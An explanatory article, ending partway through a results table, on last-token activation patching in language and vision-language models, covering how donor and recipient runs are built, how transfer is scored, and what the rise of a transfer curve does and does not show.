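# Activation patching at the last token: finding the layer where a language or vision-language model settles a decision

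## What does it mean to copy a state from one run of a model into another?

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a neural network's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs one model on two inputs, saves an internal state from the first run, and writes it over the corresponding state in the second run before that run has finished. If the second run's answer changes, the copied state carried something the answer depends on. The run that supplies the state is called the donor run, and the run that receives it is called the recipient run. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the three terms as equivalent.

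One version of the experiment copies only the state at the last token of the input, and repeats the copy at every layer. Plotting the effect against the layer gives a transfer curve. Researchers use this curve to judge at what depth a model settles a decision, such as whether to answer "red" or "blue" to a question about a picture.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers. The five vision-language models in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, have 28 to 48.

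Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. (The equations omit a rescaling step before each block.) Both lines are sums: each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.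 The state after layer 20 is thus the token's original vector plus everything that twenty layers have added at that position. Copying it moves the whole total, and a successful copy at layer 20 may owe everything to layer 12.

Within a layer, only attention moves information between positions, because the feed-forward block works on each position separately. At each position, each of the attention block's several heads assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, sums transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at that position. To show what a model could do without this, Elhage and colleagues consider one with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is learn common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

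A mask stops every position from reading the positions after it. The last token is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole input, and it is also the one from which the model predicts. After the final layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the last position $n$ by an output matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

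$$p = \text{softmax}(x_n^L W_U)$$

This formula uses only the last token's position. Two runs with the same vector there have the same next-token scores, even if their inputs differ, so copying that vector after the last layer always reproduces the donor's prediction.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The last token, "downtown", names no city, so attention at some layer has to bring information about the Space Needle to that position. Suppose the donor run gets this prompt and the recipient run gets the same sentence about the Willis Tower, which is in Chicago. Before the first layer, the two vectors at "downtown" are identical, so copying one over the other changes nothing. After the last layer, copying the donor's vector into the recipient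 run changes the prediction from "Chicago" to "Seattle". The purpose of sweeping over the layers is to find the depth in between at which the prediction changes.

After a state is copied in at a middle layer, the later layers still update the last position, which can still attend to the recipient's own earlier tokens, including "Willis Tower". The copy doesn't change the states of those earlier tokens, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to the last position.

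### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model is a language model with extra parts that handle images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the common arrangement. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model receives a single sequence, with the projected image first and the text after it. The image positions are called visual tokens, and the layers process them like any other tokens. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix. Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, uses a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

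Because the image comes first and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the visual tokens contain no information about the question. The question tokens and the last token can both attend to the visual tokens, so information about the image can reach the last token either directly or through the question tokens.

Other models have no visual tokens in the sequence and instead add cross-attention layers, in which the text positions read the encoder's output. *Flamingo* (2022) describes an early version, with such a layer before every block of the language model in the smallest model and before every seventh block in the largest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer in Meta's Llama 3. Liu and colleagues count 8 of them among the 40 layers of the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision. The last token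 in such a model can take in image information at several depths without going through any earlier position.

A third group of models feeds in visual tokens at the start and then adds more image information at deeper layers. The design comes from DeepStack, which gives the language model a view of the whole image at the input and adds higher-resolution crops after each of the first four layers. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the states of the first three language-model layers. Liu and colleagues class Qwen3-VL as a model that joins image and text only at the input. This classification omits the later additions.

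Researchers cannot tell from the wiring alone which entry the answer depends on. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photograph, sent the altered version to one entry and the original to the other, and asked for the object's colour. In DeepStack, 63% of answers changed when only the deeper entries received the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. By contrast, in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, altering the input changed 65% to 74% of answers and altering the deeper entries changed none.

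That division of labour also depends on how sharp the image is. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting features at the deeper entries switched 20% of the larger Qwen model's answers when the input image was sharp, and 81% when Du and colleagues blurred it mildly. With the same blur but no conflict, the model still answered every question correctly. This matters less for patching in the middle of either model, because all the entries lie within the first four layers and a mid-depth state is computed after them.

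### Why researchers intervene

Many methods for studying a model's internal states only observe them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as an object's colour, from those states. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which token already scores highest. In their survey of these methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the logit lens assumes intermediate states use the same coordinates as the final one. This assumption often holds for the residual stream but is less accurate in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer.

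Neither method shows that the model uses the information the researcher has found. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a state may contain information by coincidence, and that it is hard to distinguish between what the probe has learned and what the model has learned. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in the output.

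An intervention avoids this problem because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. If the recipient run's answer changes when the state is copied in, the copied state caused the change. Medical researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison. As Vig and colleagues note, nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have fared on drug B. But a researcher can run a model on the same sentence as often as necessary, with any alteration.

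Zhang and colleagues rate interventions as strong causal evidence and probes as weak, but each intervention needs its own run. Patching 36 layers one at a time at the last token takes 36 recipient runs for every pair of inputs, and doing the same at every position takes 36 runs per token. They also warn of artifacts. A state copied from one context into another can produce a combination that the model would never reach by itself, and its response may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

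Attention knockout and steering are interventions related to patching. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions in a range of layers, for instance by extending the attention mask, to test whether the model depends on that route for information. Steering alters an internal state to change the model's behaviour, typically by rescaling part of the state or adding a vector that the researcher has constructed.

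### Where the technique came from

In the first of the three founding papers, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, a framework from the study of medical treatments that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which has an effect of its own. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", one of their models gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find how much of this change passed through a given neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set that neuron to the value it took in the sentence about the man. In current terms, the sentence about the man was the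 donor and the sentence about the nurse was the recipient.

They intervened on attention heads in a similar way, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The first six heads their procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. An untrained copy of the model showed no such concentration.

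Geiger and colleagues copied states between runs to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, not just to locate an effect. They called the operation an interchange intervention and illustrated it with addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location. The recipient input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the state at that location from donor to recipient should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. A match for every pair of inputs confirms that the location holds the partial sum and that the network uses it.

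Their real test case was logically complex sentence pairs, on which a model based on BERT (an older language model that reads text in both directions) was right about 88% of the time. The interchange interventions indicated that this model partly followed the logical structure of the sentences. A simpler network that scored 46% showed no sign of doing so. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the approach into a general theory.

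The closest precedent for the layer-by-layer sweep is a method that Meng and colleagues called causal tracing, from their work on factual recall. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, once normally and once with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In further runs, they kept the noise but copied in the state from the normal run at one position and one layer, and measured how far that probability recovered.

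Restoring states had a strong effect in two regions. The first was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the single state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect there, peaking at 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. The second region was the final layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention mattered more. The authors inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact while processing the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), found a similar pattern in another model, GPT-J, but there attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject.

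Meng and colleagues treated the early region as their discovery and called the late one "unsurprising" because it sits immediately before the prediction. Researchers use last-token transfer experiments to find the layer where that late region begins. Many of these experiments also use a second real input instead of noise, as Geiger and colleagues did.

The models in these papers are small by present standards, but patching still requires access to a model's internal states, both to save them and to overwrite them during a run. A service that returns only text allows neither, so published studies use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Qwen3-VL, LLaVA and Llama-3.2-Vision are all open-weight.

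## How is a last-token transfer experiment run?

The smallest version of the experiment takes three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) lists them as one on the donor input, one on the recipient input, and one on the recipient input with the donor's state copied in. A full study repeats the third run at every layer, for many pairs of inputs and usually in both directions.

Many authors call the donor run the source and the recipient run the target, base or destination. Others treat one input as the original and the other as a damaged version, and call their runs clean and corrupted. Either the clean or the corrupted run can be the donor.

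### Building and filtering the pairs

The two inputs of a matched pair should differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible, because patching can only trace what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give examples in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation traces the language. Pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model looks up. A sweep between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find whatever makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts need it equally.

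Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave language models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. Some donor prompts change one digit of the input, which changes the correct answer, and others swap the two answer words to separate the condition from the answer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, asked vision-language models whether a request is safe in the situation a picture shows. In their text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. With a picture of a cliff edge, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In their image pairs, the request stays the same and the picture changes, as when a traffic light turns red or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer.

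For some of their analyses, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues kept only text pairs that had the same number of tokens and differed in just one. Last-token patching needs less alignment than patching in the middle of the input, since every input has a last token. Equal lengths still help because they keep that token at the same position in both runs.

The researcher then runs the model on both inputs and keeps only the pairs for which it gives the intended answer to each. If the model gives the same answer to both, there may be almost no difference in output for the copied state to transfer. If the model gets the donor input wrong, a successful copy will not produce the predicted answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar included a combination of model and language only if accuracy was at least 85%, and then discarded every item for which the model answered any donor prompt incorrectly.

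This filter can remove most of the data. Of 60 image pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered both sides correctly for 28, InternVL3-8B for 15 and Gemma-3-12B for 23. The resulting curves describe how these models reach a correct answer and may not hold for the pairs the models got wrong.

### Copying one layer at a time

For each remaining pair, the procedure is:

1. Run the donor input once and save the last-token state after every layer.
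2. Run the recipient input once without changes and record the scores of the two candidate answers.
3. Run the recipient input again, and after layer $l$ replace its last-token state with the donor's state from the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the two scores again.
5. Discard the altered run and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer.

In symbols, step 3 is

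$$x_{\text{last}}^{l}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow x_{\text{last}}^{l}(\text{donor})$$

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a more general form of this experiment. The donor run includes written reasoning, and the copied state may come from any of its positions.

Step 4 requires less work than a complete run because the copy leaves the earlier positions unchanged. The researcher can store their keys and values (the vectors attention uses to get information from a position) from step 2 and recompute only the last position. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared this shortcut with full recomputation and obtained the same probabilities to about one part in a million. They also confirmed that a copy after the final layer reproduces the donor's answer exactly, which is a convenient test of the code.

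### Scoring the result

Let $A$ be the donor's answer and $B$ the recipient's. The logit difference is $\text{LD} = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$, which is positive when the model prefers the donor's answer. Transfer at layer $l$ is the share of the gap between the two unmodified runs that the copied state closes:

$$T_l = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched at } l} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

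A value of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's preference. A value below 0 means the copy pushed the model away from the donor's answer, and a value above 1 means it produced a stronger preference for that answer than the donor's.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues put probabilities in the same formula:

$$T_l^{P} = \frac{P_{\text{patched at } l} - P_{\text{recipient}}}{P_{\text{donor}} - P_{\text{recipient}}}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{LD}}}$$

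Here $P$ is the probability of $A$ when $A$ and $B$ are the only options. Other studies use the probability of $A$ among all tokens in the vocabulary, which also depends on how much probability the model gives to other tokens.

Both formulas require each answer to begin with a different token. Numbers often take several tokens, and two numbers may share the first one. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values off bar charts, therefore scores whole answers. It feeds each candidate answer to the model token by token, adds up the log-probabilities, and uses the difference between the two sums in place of the logit difference. It also checks that no pair has a gap close to zero, because dividing by a tiny gap would turn a negligible effect into a very large transfer value. Thavarasa and Sukumar used a similar score for answers such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog",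 and found the same change of behaviour between layers 22 and 23 of Gemma-3-4B as with one-token answers.

A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the copy changes the recipient's answer to the donor's. With $N$ pairs it is

$$F_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{LD}_{i,l} > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P_{i,l}(A) + P_{i,l}(B) \geq g\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise, and $P_{i,l}$ is a probability over the whole vocabulary. The second condition is a gate on the total probability of the two answers, for which Thavarasa and Sukumar set $g = 0.30$. Suppose a copied state wrecks the output, leaving "cat" with a probability of 0.02%, "dog" with 0.01% and the rest on unrelated tokens. The logit difference still favours "cat", so without the gate this would count as a flip. As a test, they inserted random vectors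 of matching length, and with the gate in place only about 2% of answers flipped.

A suitable gate depends on the model. In the three main models of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, "Yes" and "No" together received at least 99.7% of the probability before any intervention, so a fall to 30% would clearly indicate damage. In Muse-Glimmer-30B, which they tested later, that minimum was 42%, so a patch could push an ordinary output below the gate without doing much harm.

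### A worked example

Suppose a model has six layers. The logit difference is −2 in the recipient run and +3 in the donor run, so the gap is 5. Copying the donor's state after each layer in turn gives the values in the second column.

| Layer | Logit difference after the copy | Transfer (logit difference) | Probability of the donor's answer | Transfer (probability) | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
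| 1 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | no |
| 2 | −1.9 | 0.02 | 0.130 | 0.01 | no |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.269 | 0.18 | no |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.881 | 0.91 | yes |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.948 | 0.99 | yes |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.953 | 1 | yes |

At layer 4, for instance, the copy moves the logit difference from −2 to 2, which closes 4/5 = 0.80 of the full gap of 5. In probabilities, the same copy produces a change of 0.762 out of a gap of 0.833, which closes 0.91 of it.

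The saturation layer is the first layer from which transfer stays within a stated margin of its plateau. With a margin of 0.1, it is layer 5 by logit difference and layer 4 by probability. The two results differ because probability flattens as it approaches 1, so the last part of a rise in logit difference barely changes it. Both metrics first exceed one half at layer 4, where the flip also happens.

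The distortion grows with the donor's confidence. If the donor's logit difference were 8 instead of 3, a patched value of 3 would give a transfer of 0.50 by logit difference and 0.95 by probability. Gaps of about this size are common; the median for the image pairs of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues was between 7.1 and 17.4, depending on the model. But changing the metric moved their midpoint layer, the first at which mean transfer exceeds one half, by at most one layer, because transfer at the last token rose steeply. The choice of metric would matter more if transfer rose gradually.

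Logit difference can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how likely the two answers are overall. In the example, a patch that made both answers equally unlikely would have a logit difference of 0, and hence a transfer of 0.4. The difference also doesn't show which answer's score changed. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) copied states to make models give a newer fact instead of an outdated one. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the copy made the outdated answer less likely, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B it raised the log-probability of both answers, by 0.88 for the newer and 0.26 for the older. Reporting the two scores separately, along with their combined probability, therefore helps.

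### How much the metric matters

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much results depend on such choices in models of up to 6 billion parameters. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, on which GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49%. They patched feed-forward outputs five layers at a time and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens. When the recipient prompt named a different subject, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times as large as at the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

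Their other main test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, and the missed head's effect was −0.022.

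They recommend logit difference for this reason, and because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both candidates equally, such as a head that promotes every name. They also warn about patching several layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, patching 3, 5 or 10 feed-forward layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. This problem does not arise when a researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last token and scores only the next token, because each copy overwrites the previous one. For example, copying at layers 10 to 14 gives the same result as copying at layer 14 alone.

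### Restoring and corrupting

In an experiment with a clean and a corrupted input, the researcher can copy states in either direction. Copying from the clean run to the corrupted run shows which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and explain why using an example in which component C computes the output from components A and B.

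If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't repair the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A repairs the output, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact. The second case occurs in real models, some of which have backup attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

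The same logic applies to the last token if A is the copied state and B is whatever the later layers still read from the recipient's earlier tokens. The restoring curve rises at a later layer than the corrupting curve if the answer needs both A and B, and at an earlier layer if either is enough. A difference between the two curves suggests that later layers still use the rest of the input.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found little difference between the two patching directions. Copying safe states into unsafe runs put the midpoint layer for image pairs at 44 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Copying unsafe states into safe runs put it at 45, 20 and 25. The two directions agreed less well in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which patched 160 pairs of prompts about short-term and long-term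 options. The effects of the feed-forward outputs at layers 33 and 35 depended on the direction, and on one metric the asymmetry in the residual stream was already close to its peak by layer 24.

Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested both but pooled them in each curve, which would hide any difference between them. Many matched pairs have no clean or corrupted member, since "red" is as good an answer as "blue". Plotting the two directions separately is still useful for these pairs, because the later layers may treat the two answers differently.

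### Noise or a second real input

Researchers produce the contrast between runs in two main ways. They either add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did with the subject's name, or replace those tokens with comparable ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum".

Adding noise and replacing tokens can lead to different conclusions. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was hardly visible with replaced tokens, and across several settings it was two to five times as high with noise. When they patched feed-forward layers at the last token in an arithmetic test on GPT-J, however, replacing tokens concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did for addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

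Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates internal states unlike any that arose in training, which stops the model's mechanisms from working normally. In intact runs on the sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the full logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend replacement wherever the tokens can be aligned.

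Images have no obvious counterpart to swapping a word, and an earlier patching study of the vision-language model BLIP used noise. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) proposed using pairs of real images that differ in one labelled property. A puppy lying on grass might be paired with a goat lying on grass, or a happy face with an angry one, and the model has to choose between the two descriptions. In BLIP and LLaVA, patching feed-forward layers with these pairs identified early and middle layers as important, whereas patching with noise identified only the last. Pairs made by an image generator gave similar results to the photographs.

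Golovanevsky and colleagues argue against noise partly because earlier studies had also found the middle layers important. This is weaker than independent evidence that the noise result is wrong, particularly since some of those studies used noise themselves. The concern about unnatural inputs does not depend on this argument. Real photographs have a different drawback, because a picture of a goat and one of a puppy also differ in background, lighting and pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues rely on evidence that image encoders tolerate such variation.

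Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues controlled the difference between the two images more tightly. They pasted only the edited region into the original picture because their image editor had also altered some pixels outside it. The two images then differed in a median of 2.65% of their area. The midpoint layers were the same without this correction.

They also tried adding noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe picture in the same image pairs. With three attempts per pair, the noise changed the answer to "safe" at least once in only 28 of 66 pairs. In the runs where the answer changed, restoring the last-token state gave midpoint layers within two layers of those from paired images. In this kind of experiment, noise therefore mainly reduced the number of usable cases and hardly changed which layer was identified. The larger disagreements reported by Zhang and Nanda, and by Golovanevsky and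 colleagues, concern individual components, such as feed-forward outputs and attention heads. Not everyone has switched to paired images. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still corrupted all visual tokens with noise at three standard deviations, enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

### What it costs

Each pair needs a donor run, an unmodified recipient run, and one patched run per layer. Patching in the second direction adds only another patched run per layer, since the two unmodified runs can swap roles. For a model with 36 layers, both directions together take 74 forward passes per pair, or 14,800 for 200 pairs.

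Most of these passes are short because, with stored keys and values, a patched run computes only one position and only the layers above the copy. A complete sweep of 36 layers in one direction therefore takes 630 layer computations at a single position, as much as processing 17.5 extra tokens. One image can take up more than a thousand tokens. Thavarasa and Sukumar report run times of one to two hours per language for Gemma-3-4B on a single graphics processor. Attribution patching needs fewer runs because it uses gradients to estimate the effect at every layer from two forward passes and one backward pass. However, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that it closely matched real patching in only one of two robot-control models.

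## What does the rise of a transfer curve measure?

For any two inputs that end in the same token and lead to different answers, a language model's architecture guarantees that transfer is 0 before the first layer and 1 after the last. Every such transfer curve has to rise somewhere, so the rise alone is not evidence that the model makes a decision at the last token, and only the location and shape of the rise are informative.

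### Why both ends are fixed

Let $h_l^D$ and $h_l^R$ be the last-token states after layer $l$ in the donor and recipient runs, where $l = 0$ means before the first layer. If both inputs end in the same token, as in the Space Needle example, then $h_0^D = h_0^R$ and $T_0 = 0$. In GPT-2, the inputs must also have the same length, because the model adds a vector for each token's position. Most matched pairs end in the same token because both prompts end in the same words, such as "Answer:", or in the same chat marker.

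After the final layer $L$, the copied state alone determines the scores for the next token, so $T_L = 1$.

This second result holds only for the first token of the answer. No later position uses the output of the final layer, so the model computes the second answer token from the recipient's input. Suppose the two answers are 41 and 47, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. Copying the activation after the last layer doesn't affect the choice between 1 and 7, so transfer for the whole answer is 0 at that layer.

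For one-token answers, the two ends also fix the sum of all the changes from layer to layer:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} (T_l - T_{l-1}) = T_L - T_0 = 1$$

The experiment can only show how this total is distributed over the layers. Even a network with random weights would produce a curve that goes from 0 to 1, as long as its two outputs differed.

Patches at other positions can also have guaranteed results. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, and then swapped the labels. Copying the attention keys and values of the label tokens at every layer reproduced the effect of the swap exactly. They prove that this must happen in any transformer, because the two inputs differ only in their labels, and remark that the test "only checks the harness". Narrower patches were more informative.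 In Qwen3-4B, copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect.

The fixed end of a curve also helps check the conclusions researchers draw from it. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had Llama-3-8B choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ___ to pass the exam". Copying the last-token state flipped the answer from around layer 15. They conclude that higher layers only transmit the decision, and that swapping activations there cannot reverse the output. The second conclusion may be true of one layer's attention output, or of the state at the word "yet", but it cannot be true of the complete last-token state, because copying that state after the final layer must reproduce the donor's answer.

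### What later layers still read from the recipient

Between the two ends, the patched run mixes the donor's last-token state with the recipient's earlier tokens. Let $C_l$ stand for everything that layers above $l$ can read from the earlier positions, and let $F_l$ be the function that turns the last-token state and $C_l$ into a logit difference. The three runs are then

$$\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} = F_l(h_l^D, C_l^D), \quad \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}} = F_l(h_l^R, C_l^R), \quad \text{LD}_{\text{patched at } l} = F_l(h_l^D, C_l^R)$$

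Putting these into the definition of transfer gives

$$1 - T_l = \frac{F_l(h_l^D, C_l^D) - F_l(h_l^D, C_l^R)}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

The shortfall from full transfer is thus the share of the gap that still depends on what later layers read from the earlier tokens. Even when transfer is near 0 at layer 10, the last token may already hold a good deal of relevant information that later layers replace or outweigh with information from the recipient's input.

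The same thing happens at positions before the last. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped the names in the recipient input, then copied in the states of certain marker tokens from a run with the original names. Copies before layer 13 restored less than 5% of the original preference, because the markers read the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16. On one set of prompts, restoration passed 90% at layer 16.

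*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) reports a case of the mixture in models answering questions about short stories. Suppose the donor input asks for the city in one story, while the recipient input asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8b, copying the last-token state before layer 13 left the recipient's answer, "Bob", unchanged. After layer 27, the copy produced the donor's answer, the city in the donor's own story. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris", which answers the donor's question about the recipient's story. The same effect appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

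The curve therefore depends on what differs between the two inputs. If they share a story but have different questions, applying the donor's question to the recipient's story gives the donor's answer, so transfer should be high by layer 15. If they share a question but have different stories, it gives the recipient's answer, so transfer should stay low until much later. Both curves would be correct, because information about the question reaches the last token before information from the story does.

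### Arrival and computation

A rise in the transfer curve at the last token shows the layer at which decisive information reaches that position. The model may have computed that information much earlier, at another position.

Consider a model with 20 layers and two inputs that differ in one word. At layer 5, a later word reads the differing word and computes the property under study, such as whether the sentence is a complaint. At layer 12, the last token reads the result from the later word. Nothing else affects the answer. Copying the state of each position in turn gives the following transfer:

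| State copied | After layers 0–4 | After layers 5–11 | After layers 12–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later word | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later word and last token together | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model computes the property at the later word's position in layer 5, but the last-token curve doesn't rise until layer 12. Copying the later word's state identifies both layers, because it starts to work at layer 5 and stops working at layer 12, when the property has already reached the last token. Copying the states of the later word and the last token together gives a curve that rises at layer 5.

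Now suppose the last token reads the differing word directly at layer 12 and computes the property itself. The last-token curve is the same as before, but the results at the other positions change. Copying the later word never works, and copying the differing word works through layer 11 instead of layer 4.

Real models may collect the information over several layers, and the curve then rises only once they have collected most of it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how models choose between what a text says and what they already know. Copying the whole last-token state switched this choice in Llama-3.1-8B after layer 16. By patching the attention blocks separately, the researchers found that attention in layers 13 to 16 brings in the instruction. The paper points out that copying the whole state cannot show this.

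### Matching names across scripts

A relay like the one in the toy model appears in *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names belong to the same person. With Marathi prompts, the model recognised 35.1% of matching pairs when both names were in Latin script but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It rejected almost all pairs that didn't match.

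For the patching experiment, they selected matching pairs that the model consistently got wrong in Devanagari and right with Latin-script names, and used the Latin-script run as the donor. They scored each copy by how far it moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no" towards "yes", without dividing by the gap. The table gives the mean change for 53 pairs with Marathi prompts.

| Layer of the copy | Second name | Question mark | Last token |
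|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.80 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 3.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 6.21 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 5.84 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 11.10 |
| 19 | 0.17 | 2.07 | 15.25 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 18.39 |

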